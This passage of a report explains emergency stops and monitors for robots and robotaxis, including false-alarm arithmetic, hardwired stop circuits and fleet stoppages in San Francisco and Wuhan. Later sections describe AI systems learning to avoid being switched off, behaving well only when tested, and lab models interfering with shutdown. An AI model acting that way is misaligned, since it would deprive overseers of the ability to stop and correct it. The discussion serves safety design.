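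*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects when a robot is falling behind. It estimates how much of the task remains and subtracts the amount that should remain at that point. If a task usually takes 20 seconds and the estimate after 10 seconds is that 80% remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The method reached an AUROC of about 0.78 both in simulation and on real tasks. It is well suited to detecting a stuck robot, but it could miss one that endangers somebody while making normal progress.

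Elapsed time alone raises that score and may account for much of the apparent success of failure predictors generally. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the monitor with a clock that had no access to the robot or its surroundings. Successful runs usually end as soon as the robot finishes, while failed runs continue until a time limit, so a clock can identify most failures by flagging any run still going after most successes have ended. In one of FIPER's tasks, the clock's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged) was 97%, against 71% for FIPER. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks.

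The clock's alarms came late, and it never significantly beat FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms. FIPER also did better than chance on two tasks among runs still under way after a quarter of the maximum time, so it detects something besides delay. But in a separate test of 1,248 runs, adding camera information to a monitor that already used the robot's movements raised the AUROC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 the researchers had set as a useful gain. They consider useful early warning unproven.

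These monitors also predict failed tasks, not injuries. In the largest group of simulated runs that Podolinsky and colleagues used, 37% of the failures were cases of handling the wrong object. A robot that knocked somebody's hand aside and then finished the job would count as a success.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent monitor mostly stops machines that were doing nothing wrong, if real danger is rare enough. Suppose that a warehouse cart has one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, and that its monitor detects 99% of them and gives one false alarm per 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the operator can expect

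- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 justified stops, and
- 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 false ones.

The share of stops that are justified is 0.99 ÷ 100.99, or about 1%. That share would barely change even if the monitor caught every real failure. The monitor would have to give about one-hundredth as many false alarms for half of the stops to be justified.

Podolinsky and colleagues write the same calculation as a formula. If a share *π* of runs fail, the probability that an alarm is justified is

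*π* × detection rate ÷ (*π* × detection rate + (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate).

By one calculation, at least 58% to 71% of a robot monitor's alarms are justified on familiar tasks, depending on the settings. But more than half of the runs behind this calculation failed. If a robot failed only once in 1,000 runs, and its monitor caught 58% of failures and raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs, about 0.6% of the alarms would be justified.

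Suppose the warehouse has 50 carts that each work 20 hours a day, for a total of 1,000 hours a day. Staff would deal with ten false stops a day and one dangerous failure every ten days. After a few weeks, they would expect the next alarm to be false, and they would usually be right. They may start resetting carts without looking, and a manager whose deliveries are late may ask for a less sensitive monitor.

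One common way to make a monitor less sensitive is to require several warnings in a row. *EvoEye* (2026) reports that this generally lowered detection for every driving monitor tested. Its own monitor detected only 34.7% of unsafe scenarios when it required ten consecutive warnings. In another encounter from *AutoAgent0*, an uncertainty monitor required three consecutive warnings but did not reach that number, and the car hit a pedestrian. Uber's system also waited for confirmation when it suppressed braking for one second.

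Suppose a looser setting on the carts cuts false alarms by 90% but also lowers the detection rate to 80%, and every missed failure injures someone.

| Monitor | False stops in the warehouse | Share of stops justified | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 10 a day | 1% | One every 1,000 days |
| Looser setting | 1 a day | 7% | One every 50 days |
| Switched off | None | – | One every 10 days |

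The manager notices the benefit of the looser setting on the first day, but the harm, twenty times as many injuries, might not become apparent for months. This makes loosening a monitor tempting even for people who take safety seriously.

A better approach is to make false alarms less disruptive. If a cart slows down for two seconds and then resumes on its own, a hundred false alarms add only a few minutes of delay, which is well worth it to prevent one injury. Designers can use a sensitive trigger for slowing down and require stronger evidence for a stop that somebody has to reset. Rashid's monitor has graded responses of this kind. This approach works less well for cars, because braking unnecessarily in fast traffic can itself cause a collision.

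### Relying on a person to notice

People can recognise dangers that designers set no limit for, but they need time to notice, decide and reach a control. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated driving and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 40 mph travels 48 metres in that time. People take longer when there is no emergency. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when they felt ready. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if the drivers had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds.

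These drivers mostly had a signal to take over. A safety driver, who supervises a test vehicle from behind the wheel, often has to notice the failure unaided after hours of uneventful driving. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The double jumps came about two dozen times an hour, far more often than a good driving system needs a human to intervene. The safety driver in Tempe was watching television, but even a conscientious one would have found the job hard to do well.

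Software that warned drivers shortly before they needed to take over would help, but it isn't yet good enough because it misses most takeovers. *BATON* (2026) tests models on recordings of ordinary driving. At one false alarm per hour, the best model predicted 28% of takeovers, typically 3 seconds ahead, the longest warning the test allowed. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a model that gave false alarms in about 2% of ordinary driving periods predicted 33% of takeovers, and only 20% at least a second ahead.

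Robotaxi companies have moved the supervising person further from the controls. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could order the car to stop, but had no steering wheel or pedals. An employee in that seat has the same trouble staying alert as a safety driver and fewer ways to intervene. In January 2026, Tesla began giving some rides in Austin with no employee on board. Waymo's driverless service also has no staff in the car.

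That leaves three groups of people who might trigger a stop. Passengers can ask a Waymo car to pull over, but this is not an emergency stop because the car first has to find a suitable place. Passengers also have no training and little reason to watch the road. Bystanders may see what nobody else can, such as a person under the car, but they usually have no control to press. Giving them one would invite misuse. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

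Remote staff have training and camera views, but they usually connect when the car requests help, so they depend on the software to detect a problem first. In the Cruise collision, they connected within five seconds, which was still too late to prevent the pull-over.

### The argument that the button comes too late

In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz argue more generally against relying on an emergency button. They were responding to 2016 proposals about AI systems that learn from rewards. Such a system might learn to avoid being switched off, because it earns no reward while off. The proposals aim to remove that incentive, for instance by moving the system into a simulated world where it harmlessly keeps collecting rewards.

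Arnold and Scheutz accept for the sake of argument that this would work, but they object that the proposals don't explain how anybody would know when to press the button. If people wait for the system to misbehave, some of the damage has already happened, but pressing the button earlier requires a way to predict misbehaviour, which is harder. A learning system may also have picked up bad habits long before anything visible goes wrong. In one of their examples, a car learns to stop recognising pedestrians waiting at junctions, because this lets it drive through faster.

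One proposal is to test the system continually while it works, using a layer of software beneath the AI called an "ethical core". The AI can neither detect nor change this layer.

1. The core matches a simulated environment to the machine's real surroundings.
2. It copies the AI and runs the copy in the simulation, while the original carries on working.
3. It confronts the copy with a situation that has a known right answer.
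4. If the copy passes, the core discards it. If the copy fails, a small shutdown program takes control of the real machine, brings it to an orderly state and stops it.

The AI must not be able to tell a test from reality, or it could behave well only when tested. Arnold and Scheutz compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. They also argue that generating a difficult situation together with its answer is much easier than working out the answer from the situation alone, so even a very capable AI would struggle to cheat.

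This kind of testing could catch a fault that a machine would repeat whenever the same situation arose. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin after software updates, and regular simulated encounters with such buses might have revealed that the fault remained. But the test has to include the right situation and reproduce the cause of the mistake. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that passing is no guarantee and that realistic scenarios are difficult to build. Their argument about cheating also concerns whether a machine chooses the right action, whereas the warehouse cart's problem is recognising a person. To test for that, the simulation would have to reproduce the worker's posture and the light in the aisle closely enough to cause the same misclassification.

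Runtime monitors are a more direct way to decide when to press the button. A failure predictor by Podolinsky and colleagues, including Scheutz, tries to raise the alarm before a mistake begins. On new tasks, it gave this early warning for 37% of failures at one setting and 78% at another, but at the second setting more than half of the successful runs also set it off. It can't yet replace a trigger that responds to the danger itself, and Arnold and Scheutz would also keep the button as one backup among others. If a worker steps out in front of the cart, a distance sensor has to start the stop, because a test the cart passed an hour earlier doesn't help.

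## Building a stop that does not depend on the AI, and testing it

Engineers give the stop its own route from the trigger to the motors and brakes, bypassing the AI's software. It would be easiest to have the cart's scanner send the planner a stop message when it detects the warehouse worker. But that stop would work only if the planner's computer was running, read the message and acted on it, and a fault in that computer may be the reason for the stop.

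### From the button to the brake

On a cart like this one, an emergency stop might work as follows.

1. Somebody presses the red button, which forces open two electrical contacts, each in its own circuit.
2. Current stops flowing in both circuits. A safety relay, a device whose only job is to supervise such circuits, detects the change.
3. The relay opens its output contacts. This removes the voltage from the "safe torque off" inputs of the motor drive, the electronics that feed current to the motor.
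4. Without that voltage the drive can't produce torque, whatever speed the planner requests.
5. The brake loses its current too. An electromagnet was holding it open against a spring, and the spring now closes it.

For a category 1 stop, the relay first signals the drive to slow the motor and opens the output contacts after a fixed delay.

Every step works by cutting current, so a broken cable or a loose plug has the same effect as pressing the button. The scanner triggers the same steps through two outputs of its own instead of the button's contacts. An engineer can also connect a learned failure predictor in series with the button and the scanner. The predictor can then stop the cart, but it can't keep the cart moving once the button or the scanner has opened the circuit.

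Designers can lose this independence accidentally. If the scanner's measurements pass through the AI's computer, and its software removes "known objects" such as stacks of boxes, the safety system will also fail to detect the crouching worker. In Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking could have served as a separate safeguard, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

### Two channels and a relay that checks them

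A relay's contacts can spark as they open under load, and after many operations they may weld together. A second contact in series still cuts the power, but if nobody notices the first failure, the machine relies on that contact alone.

A safety relay therefore checks itself. A rigid link joins each working contact to a monitoring contact so that the two can't both be closed. If the working contact has welded shut, the monitoring contact stays open, and the relay blocks the next start. The relay also compares its two input circuits and blocks a restart if only one has opened, as can happen when something crushes a cable. Some models send different test pulses down the two circuits to detect whether the wires are touching.

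The relay's wiring also keeps the machine stopped. While the relay is on, one of its contacts supplies its coil with current. If that current is interrupted, the contact opens and the coil stays off, even after the stop button pops back out, until somebody presses a separate reset button. Many relays respond only when the person lets go of the reset button, so a reset button jammed in the pressed position can't restart the machine.

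### A heartbeat for computers

A crashed computer program may leave its last output, "all clear", switched on indefinitely. Engineers therefore make the computer send a heartbeat, a short message repeated at regular intervals. If the messages stop arriving, a separate timer opens the stop circuit. Each message carries a new number, so a frozen computer that repeats an old message fails the check.

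The designer has to choose how many missing messages to tolerate. Suppose a monitor sends the cart 20 radio messages a second, 1% of them are lost at random, and the cart travels at 1.5 metres per second.

| Cart stops after | Delay | Distance travelled in that time | False stops per cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 missing messages | 0.1 s | 15 cm | About 170 a day |
| 3 missing messages | 0.15 s | 22 cm | About 2 a day |
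| 4 missing messages | 0.2 s | 30 cm | One every two months |

If each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing four in a row is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. The cart receives about 1.7 million messages a day, so it would stop falsely about once every two months. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, for example when the cart passes behind a steel rack, so false stops would probably be more frequent.

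A heartbeat confirms that a program is running, not that its output is right. In the warehouse case, the vision computer would have sent every message on time while it classified the worker as a stack of boxes.

### Wired, wireless and cloud-based stops

| Route | If the connection fails | Who could misuse it | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire on the machine | The machine stops | Somebody standing next to it | Stops needed within a fraction of a second |
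| Radio remote control | The heartbeat ends and the machine stops | Somebody holding a paired remote | Test supervisors and large or moving machines |
| Mobile network and cloud server | The command doesn't arrive | Anyone with access to the operator's system | Holding a stopped vehicle or taking it out of service |

A wired stop button is the most dependable, but somebody has to reach it. A radio remote lets a supervisor keep a safe distance, but it causes some false stops and has a battery to charge. It also creates a new hazard, because a person in an emergency may grab a remote that is switched off or paired with another machine. Designers therefore try to make an inactive button look inactive, for instance by lighting the red button only while it works.

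Losing the connection is a harder problem for a cloud-based stop. Remote staff can't stop a vehicle that carries on without a connection, but if vehicles stop whenever the signal drops, they will block the road in tunnels. For a warehouse cart, stopping is the obvious choice. A car that can still drive safely by itself might instead continue to a suitable stopping place within a set time. In either case, a cloud-based stop is poorly suited to preventing an imminent collision. A car at 40 mph travels about 9 metres during a half-second network delay, in addition to the distance it covers before somebody notices the danger.

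An unauthorised stop can also hurt people, because a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind. The operator can require proof of identity for remote commands, record who issued each one, and reject old commands that someone resends. It can also limit what a remote stop does, so that the car pulls over if its sensors work and its path is clear. These checks should apply only to remote commands. A button on the machine should work for anyone, since the person who sees the danger may be a visitor.

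### How rarely a stop may fail

Safety integrity levels quantify how dependable a safety function is. IEC 61508, the general standard that defines them, measures this in one of two ways, depending on whether the machine needs the function more than about once a year.

| Level | Rare use: chance of failing when needed | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
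| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Level 4 is stricter still, but machinery rarely needs it.

The figure for rare use depends on how often somebody tests the stop. Suppose a stop circuit suffers dangerous undetected failures at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. These are faults that disable the stop without any visible sign until somebody tests it or needs it. Right after a successful test, the chance that such a fault is present is zero. It then grows to about λ*T* by the next test, *T* hours later, so its average over the interval is half of that:

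λ*T*/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044 for a yearly test.

On average, the stop would fail about once in 230 emergencies, which is within level 2. A monthly test would reduce this to about once in 2,700.

The warehouse operator needed a stop that failed in no more than 1 of 1,000 cases, and no more than 1 of 10,000 after a software update. A yearly test isn't enough for either. Even if only the circuit could fail, the operator would have to test it every 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks, to meet the first requirement, and every 200 hours, or about 8 days, to meet the second. Pressing a button once a week takes very little effort compared with gathering more evidence about the AI.

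A duplicate channel helps less than it appears to, because water, heat or a bad batch of parts can disable both channels. If the channels failed independently, the average chance of finding both broken would be (λ*T)²/3, or about 1 in 39,000 with yearly tests. If 5% of failures affect both, the chance is about 1 in 4,100, almost all of it from shared causes. The tester also has to check each channel separately, since a working one hides the failure of the other.

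A protective stop that people trigger every day is rated by its dangerous failures per hour. By this measure, the same circuit, at 10⁻⁶ per hour, just misses level 2. A yearly test can't improve this figure, because somebody may walk into the scanner's zone minutes after the fault appears.

### Does 99% accuracy amount to level 2?

Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor, which predicts whether a humanoid's emergency stop would succeed, provides the risk reduction that level 2 requires because it can recognise more than 99% of unsafe states. That figure does fit the rare-use column, where level 2 allows failure in up to 1% of emergencies. At the most cautious setting in their results, the monitor missed 0.62% of unsafe states.

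That limit applies to the whole safety function, though, and the monitor only triggers the stop. If the rest of the stop had the same 0.0044 failure probability as the yearly-tested circuit, the total would be about 0.0062 + 0.0044 = 0.0106, already above the limit. That total leaves out every case in which the monitor is right and the robot falls anyway. The stop also relies on the fallback controller, the balance sensors and the motors.

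The 0.62% also comes from a simulation, with the monitor set so that it raised false alarms on 38% of safe states. On states recorded from the real robot, the monitor missed 5.9%, which would correspond to level 1. In the simulation with a grippier floor, it missed 25.3%, which is too many for any level.

These percentages count single moments, many of them close together. If the monitor misses one moment and flags the next, the robot may still stop in time, so the monitor could miss a smaller share of dangerous episodes than of moments. The share could also be larger if the monitor fails to detect a whole type of fall, as seems to have happened on the grippier floor.

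The rare-use column is probably the wrong one anyway. About a third of the sampled states were unsafe, mostly while the robot was picking up or putting down its object. If the robot does each of these ten times an hour and the monitor misses 0.62% of the 20 episodes, there are 0.12 misses an hour, over 100,000 times the level 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ an hour. Most misses would hurt nobody, because harm also requires a stop at the wrong moment and a person within reach, but the operator would have to show how rare those conditions are.

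A safety integrity level also covers how carefully engineers specified, built and checked the function. Five test runs on recordings of a real robot are too few to support a claim about 1 failure in 100. The monitor is still worth having as an additional trigger. To protect people to level 2 today, it would be easier to fence off the area the robot could fall into and fit the gate with a simple switch that cuts the robot's power. This would keep people out from under a falling robot, though the robot might still break.

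### Testing the finished machine

The reliability calculation holds only if the stop is designed and wired correctly. An installer checks for mistakes in both by running acceptance tests before the machine starts work. One method is fault injection, in which the tester deliberately breaks something and checks the response.

| Injected fault | What the cart should do |
|---|---|
| Disconnect one of the button's two circuits | Stop and refuse to restart |
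| Hold one output contact closed, then press the button | Stop through the other contact and refuse to restart |
| Freeze the monitor's computer | Stop when the heartbeat times out |
| Cover the scanner's window | Stop |
| Replace the planner with a program that always requests full speed, then press the button | Stop within its usual distance |

The full-speed program is the most direct test of whether the stop is independent of the planner. If the cart takes longer than usual to stop, or doesn't stop at all, the stop depends on the planner.

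The tester also measures the stopping distance under the worst permitted conditions, which for the cart are the heaviest load, the highest speed, the steepest downward ramp and the most slippery floor. Testers should stop an arm with its joints fully extended, and a humanoid both in mid-stride and while it is reaching over a table, because a stop that works from a standing pose is weak evidence that it will work from those poses.

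Successful stops can't establish a very low failure rate by themselves. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 stops without a failure show that the rate is below 1 in 100, and showing 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 stops. So engineers estimate the rate from component data and use acceptance tests to find errors the data don't cover, such as two wires in the wrong terminals.

A software update can make the stop inadequate without changing any part of it. Suppose a new planner raises the cart's top speed from 1.5 to 1.8 metres per second. With the same 0.3-second reaction time and the same braking, the stopping distance grows from 1.2 to 1.62 metres. The relay, the brake and the scanner work as before, but the scanner's zone is now 42 centimetres too short. After each update, the operator should check that the safety settings haven't changed and repeat every test whose assumptions the update may have affected.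 If the speed limit is part of the independent safety system, few tests need repeating. For a humanoid whose fallback controller is itself a learned model, retraining that model means repeating every test of the stop.

Gao and colleagues say that developers should validate the new parameters in such an update before releasing them, and that releasing them should not yet activate them on any robot. This leaves time to test the stop before activation.

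Regulators still disagree about who should check updates. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that UN vehicle rules should cover AI through a company's processes for data, testing and change control, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Authorities would not have to re-approve each new model, so companies could fix dangerous versions quickly. But a company with good processes can still release a bad model, as Waymo's repeated updates for school buses suggest. An independent stop makes it easier to choose between checking processes and checking each model, because an authority could inspect the stop closely once, and again only when the stop or the conditions it was designed for change.

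### What a learning machine learns from a stop

Most of the machines described so far don't learn while they work, but a system that learns from rewards might also learn from being stopped. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined this possibility in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), one of the proposals that Arnold and Scheutz later criticised.

In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, staff switch the robot off and bring it inside. Because these interruptions reduce the reward it gets for working outside, the robot may learn to stay indoors even on dry days, which nobody intended.

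Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Suppose that carrying boxes is worth 10 points, sorting is worth 7, and staff interrupt half of the outdoor trips, which then earn nothing. A method called Sarsa values going outside by what the robot actually does next, including the forced stops:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

That is less than 7, so the robot stays indoors. Another method, Q-learning, bases the value of going outside on the best action available there, whether or not the robot gets to take it. The value is still 10, so the robot keeps going out.

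Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa have this property, but ordinary Sarsa does not. The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations and a robot that keeps trying every action in each of them, which it can't do if staff interrupt it every time. The proof covers only behaviour after unlimited learning, and it doesn't apply to the large neural networks in current robots, where learning about one situation changes the behaviour in others.

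A drawback of this property is that the robot doesn't learn from an interruption that it was doing something dangerous. If staff stopped it because it nearly hit somebody, they have to correct that behaviour in another way.

Developers of machines with fixed models face the same choice when they train the next version on recordings from the current one. Scoring every stopped run as a failure may teach the new model to avoid places where people press the stop button, while deleting those runs removes the best examples of danger. It would be better to label each recording with the reason for the stop.

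A circuit that cuts the motor's power stops a robot even if it has learned to avoid interruptions, provided the robot can't disable the circuit or keep people away from it. In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason not to give the software access to the circuit.

### What the rules require, and from when

| Rule | Machines | Position in early December 2026 |
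|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines sold in the EU, including robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements that the EU will add to it | Machines with high-risk AI | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Some other products with high-risk AI, such as medical devices | Applies to them from 2 August 2028 |
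| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated road vehicles | Due to take effect around the end of January 2027 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Legged and other self-balancing industrial robots | Draft |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a kill switch by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

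However, this article will not apply directly to most robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery into the group of products governed by their own sector's laws, which already included road vehicles. Manufacturers would otherwise have faced two overlapping sets of obligations, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products by a year, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Manufacturers therefore still have little official guidance on how to demonstrate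 a halt in a safe state.

The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on the day it starts to apply, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. It keeps the directive's requirement for an emergency stop on most machines and adds a requirement that autonomous mobile machines have a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely.

Existing standards don't fully cover legged robots. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to cover these robots in workplaces closed to the public. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, and a second part on installing such robots is to follow. Until the standard is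 published, manufacturers have no dedicated international standard for how a humanoid should make an emergency stop.

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN body adopted the rules on 24 June. They are not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States doesn't belong to the agreement behind the regulation.

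UN News (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible and monitor their vehicles in use. Under a parallel set of UN rules, a car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if it requests that a person take over and nobody responds, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the security company AUTOCRYPT. This is the new rules' term for what engineers have called a minimal risk condition.

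Manufacturers must also report failures to reach that condition. But according to an April 2026 paper from SAE, the engineering body behind much of the vocabulary of automated driving, the draft (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026) does not require them to report a car that reached the condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way. Manufacturers might still have to report a collision on other grounds, but they might not have to report a car that stopped as designed and blocked an ambulance, as one did in Austin.

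## Stopping a whole fleet

When one robotaxi blocked an ambulance in Austin, responders could steer it out of the way by hand. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, so many robotaxis stopped in a single evening that nobody could clear them quickly.

### Why cars stop together

Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 stops unexpectedly once a week for ten minutes. If the stops are independent, then on average fewer than one car is stopped at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are stopped at once is about 1 in 75 million. The chance is far higher in a real fleet because its cars depend on the same things.

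| What the cars share | How one event can stop many of them |
|---|---|
| Software | An update makes every car misjudge the same common situation |
| Map | One wrong entry affects every car that uses the road |
| Mobile network or server | All the cars lose contact at once, and each stops as programmed |
| Remote staff | Many cars ask for help together, and each waits for an answer |
| Depots | A power cut leaves the cars with nowhere to go |

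A stop that is fairly safe for one car can become more dangerous when others stop at the same time. Suppose a recovery crew takes 20 minutes to reach and move a car stopped in a motorway lane, and the car has a 2% chance of a serious collision in that time. A hundred such stops on different days would cause about two serious collisions. If all hundred cars stop at once and the operator has ten crews, the average wait is 110 minutes and the last cars wait 200. At the same risk per minute, the expected number of serious collisions rises to 11. The real number might be lower because a traffic jam slows everyone down, but the jam would also delay the crews.

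Traffic can usually get around one stopped car or take the next street, but a hundred stopped cars may block that street too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the San Francisco robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have had to free particular cars before others could move.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In uncertain cases, a car can request confirmation from remote assistance that it should go, and it waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

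The timeline below combines outage times from Smart Cities Dive (2025) with two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one by Waymo (2026) and one for the city, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The main outage began |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic |
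| About 3 pm | Waymo began returning cars to depots because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rose well above their usual number, and answers slowed |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance set out; a stopped Waymo car delayed it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire; a Waymo car blocked one of their units |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its ride service |
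| 6 to 8 pm | The city received the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the count also includes stops for ordinary congestion and other reasons, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo knew of two more cars that first responders had moved, but the city's records show first responders moved at least four.

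The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city thinks these figures are too low because its staff put their own duties before record-keeping, but it admits that it can't easily separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage.

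The phone line for first responders also failed. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that several experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo instead attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

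At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo explained why it had waited to suspend service. According to the Voice of San Francisco, the company wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the utility's estimates of when power would return turned out to be too optimistic. Those are reasonable grounds for waiting an hour or so in the early afternoon. But the reports peaked after the suspension, probably because empty cars still had to cross dark junctions to leave. Suspending service only stops new trips, so an operator has to do it well before its staff are overloaded, which supports Koopman's criticism.

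### How remote staff fall behind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars each need 30 seconds of help every ten minutes. They send 80 requests a minute, and each request takes half a minute, so on average

80 × 0.5 = 40 staff

are busy. With 60 people on duty, cars rarely wait. If the requests triple to 240 a minute, those 60 people can still answer only 120, so the backlog at first grows by 120 requests a minute.

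The growth then slows because a waiting car sends no new requests. A moving car now needs help about every 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so 400 moving cars send 120 requests a minute, the most the staff can answer. The system settles with about 400 cars moving and 400 stopped, and each stop lasts over three minutes instead of 30 seconds. More than 300 cars are already stopped five minutes after the surge begins.

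If the operator had parked about half the fleet before the surge, nearly as many cars would be moving, but the others would be at the kerb instead of in junctions.

Waymo's actual remote assistance capacity is hard to judge from outside. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. If every request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute, or one per car every 21 minutes. Most of these staff can only advise a car. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped car. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo declined at the hearing to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation or to say how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic.

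The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If five cars are queuing at a junction and the one in front was the last to ask for help, staff who answer requests in the order they came in must answer all five before any car can move. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and he warns that they can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would.

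Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. The company also told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and introduced a way to prioritise problems, but it gave no staffing numbers.

Reducing the number of requests is probably the most effective of these. In the example, the same 60 people could handle the surge if it were halved to 120 requests a minute. But people would then check fewer of the cars' decisions. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and the 7,000 crossings are only modest evidence that it can do without them. Even if none led to a crash, the 3/*n* rule would only put the crash rate below about 1 in 2,300 crossings, and staff had confirmed some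 of those crossings.

### The Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars were affected.

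Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. Nobody at customer service answered his calls, and after about 30 minutes the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. His trip took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. Videos showed other drivers rear-ending stopped robotaxis, though police reported no injuries.

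The police's preliminary explanation the next morning was a suspected "system failure", and on 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that five months later Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

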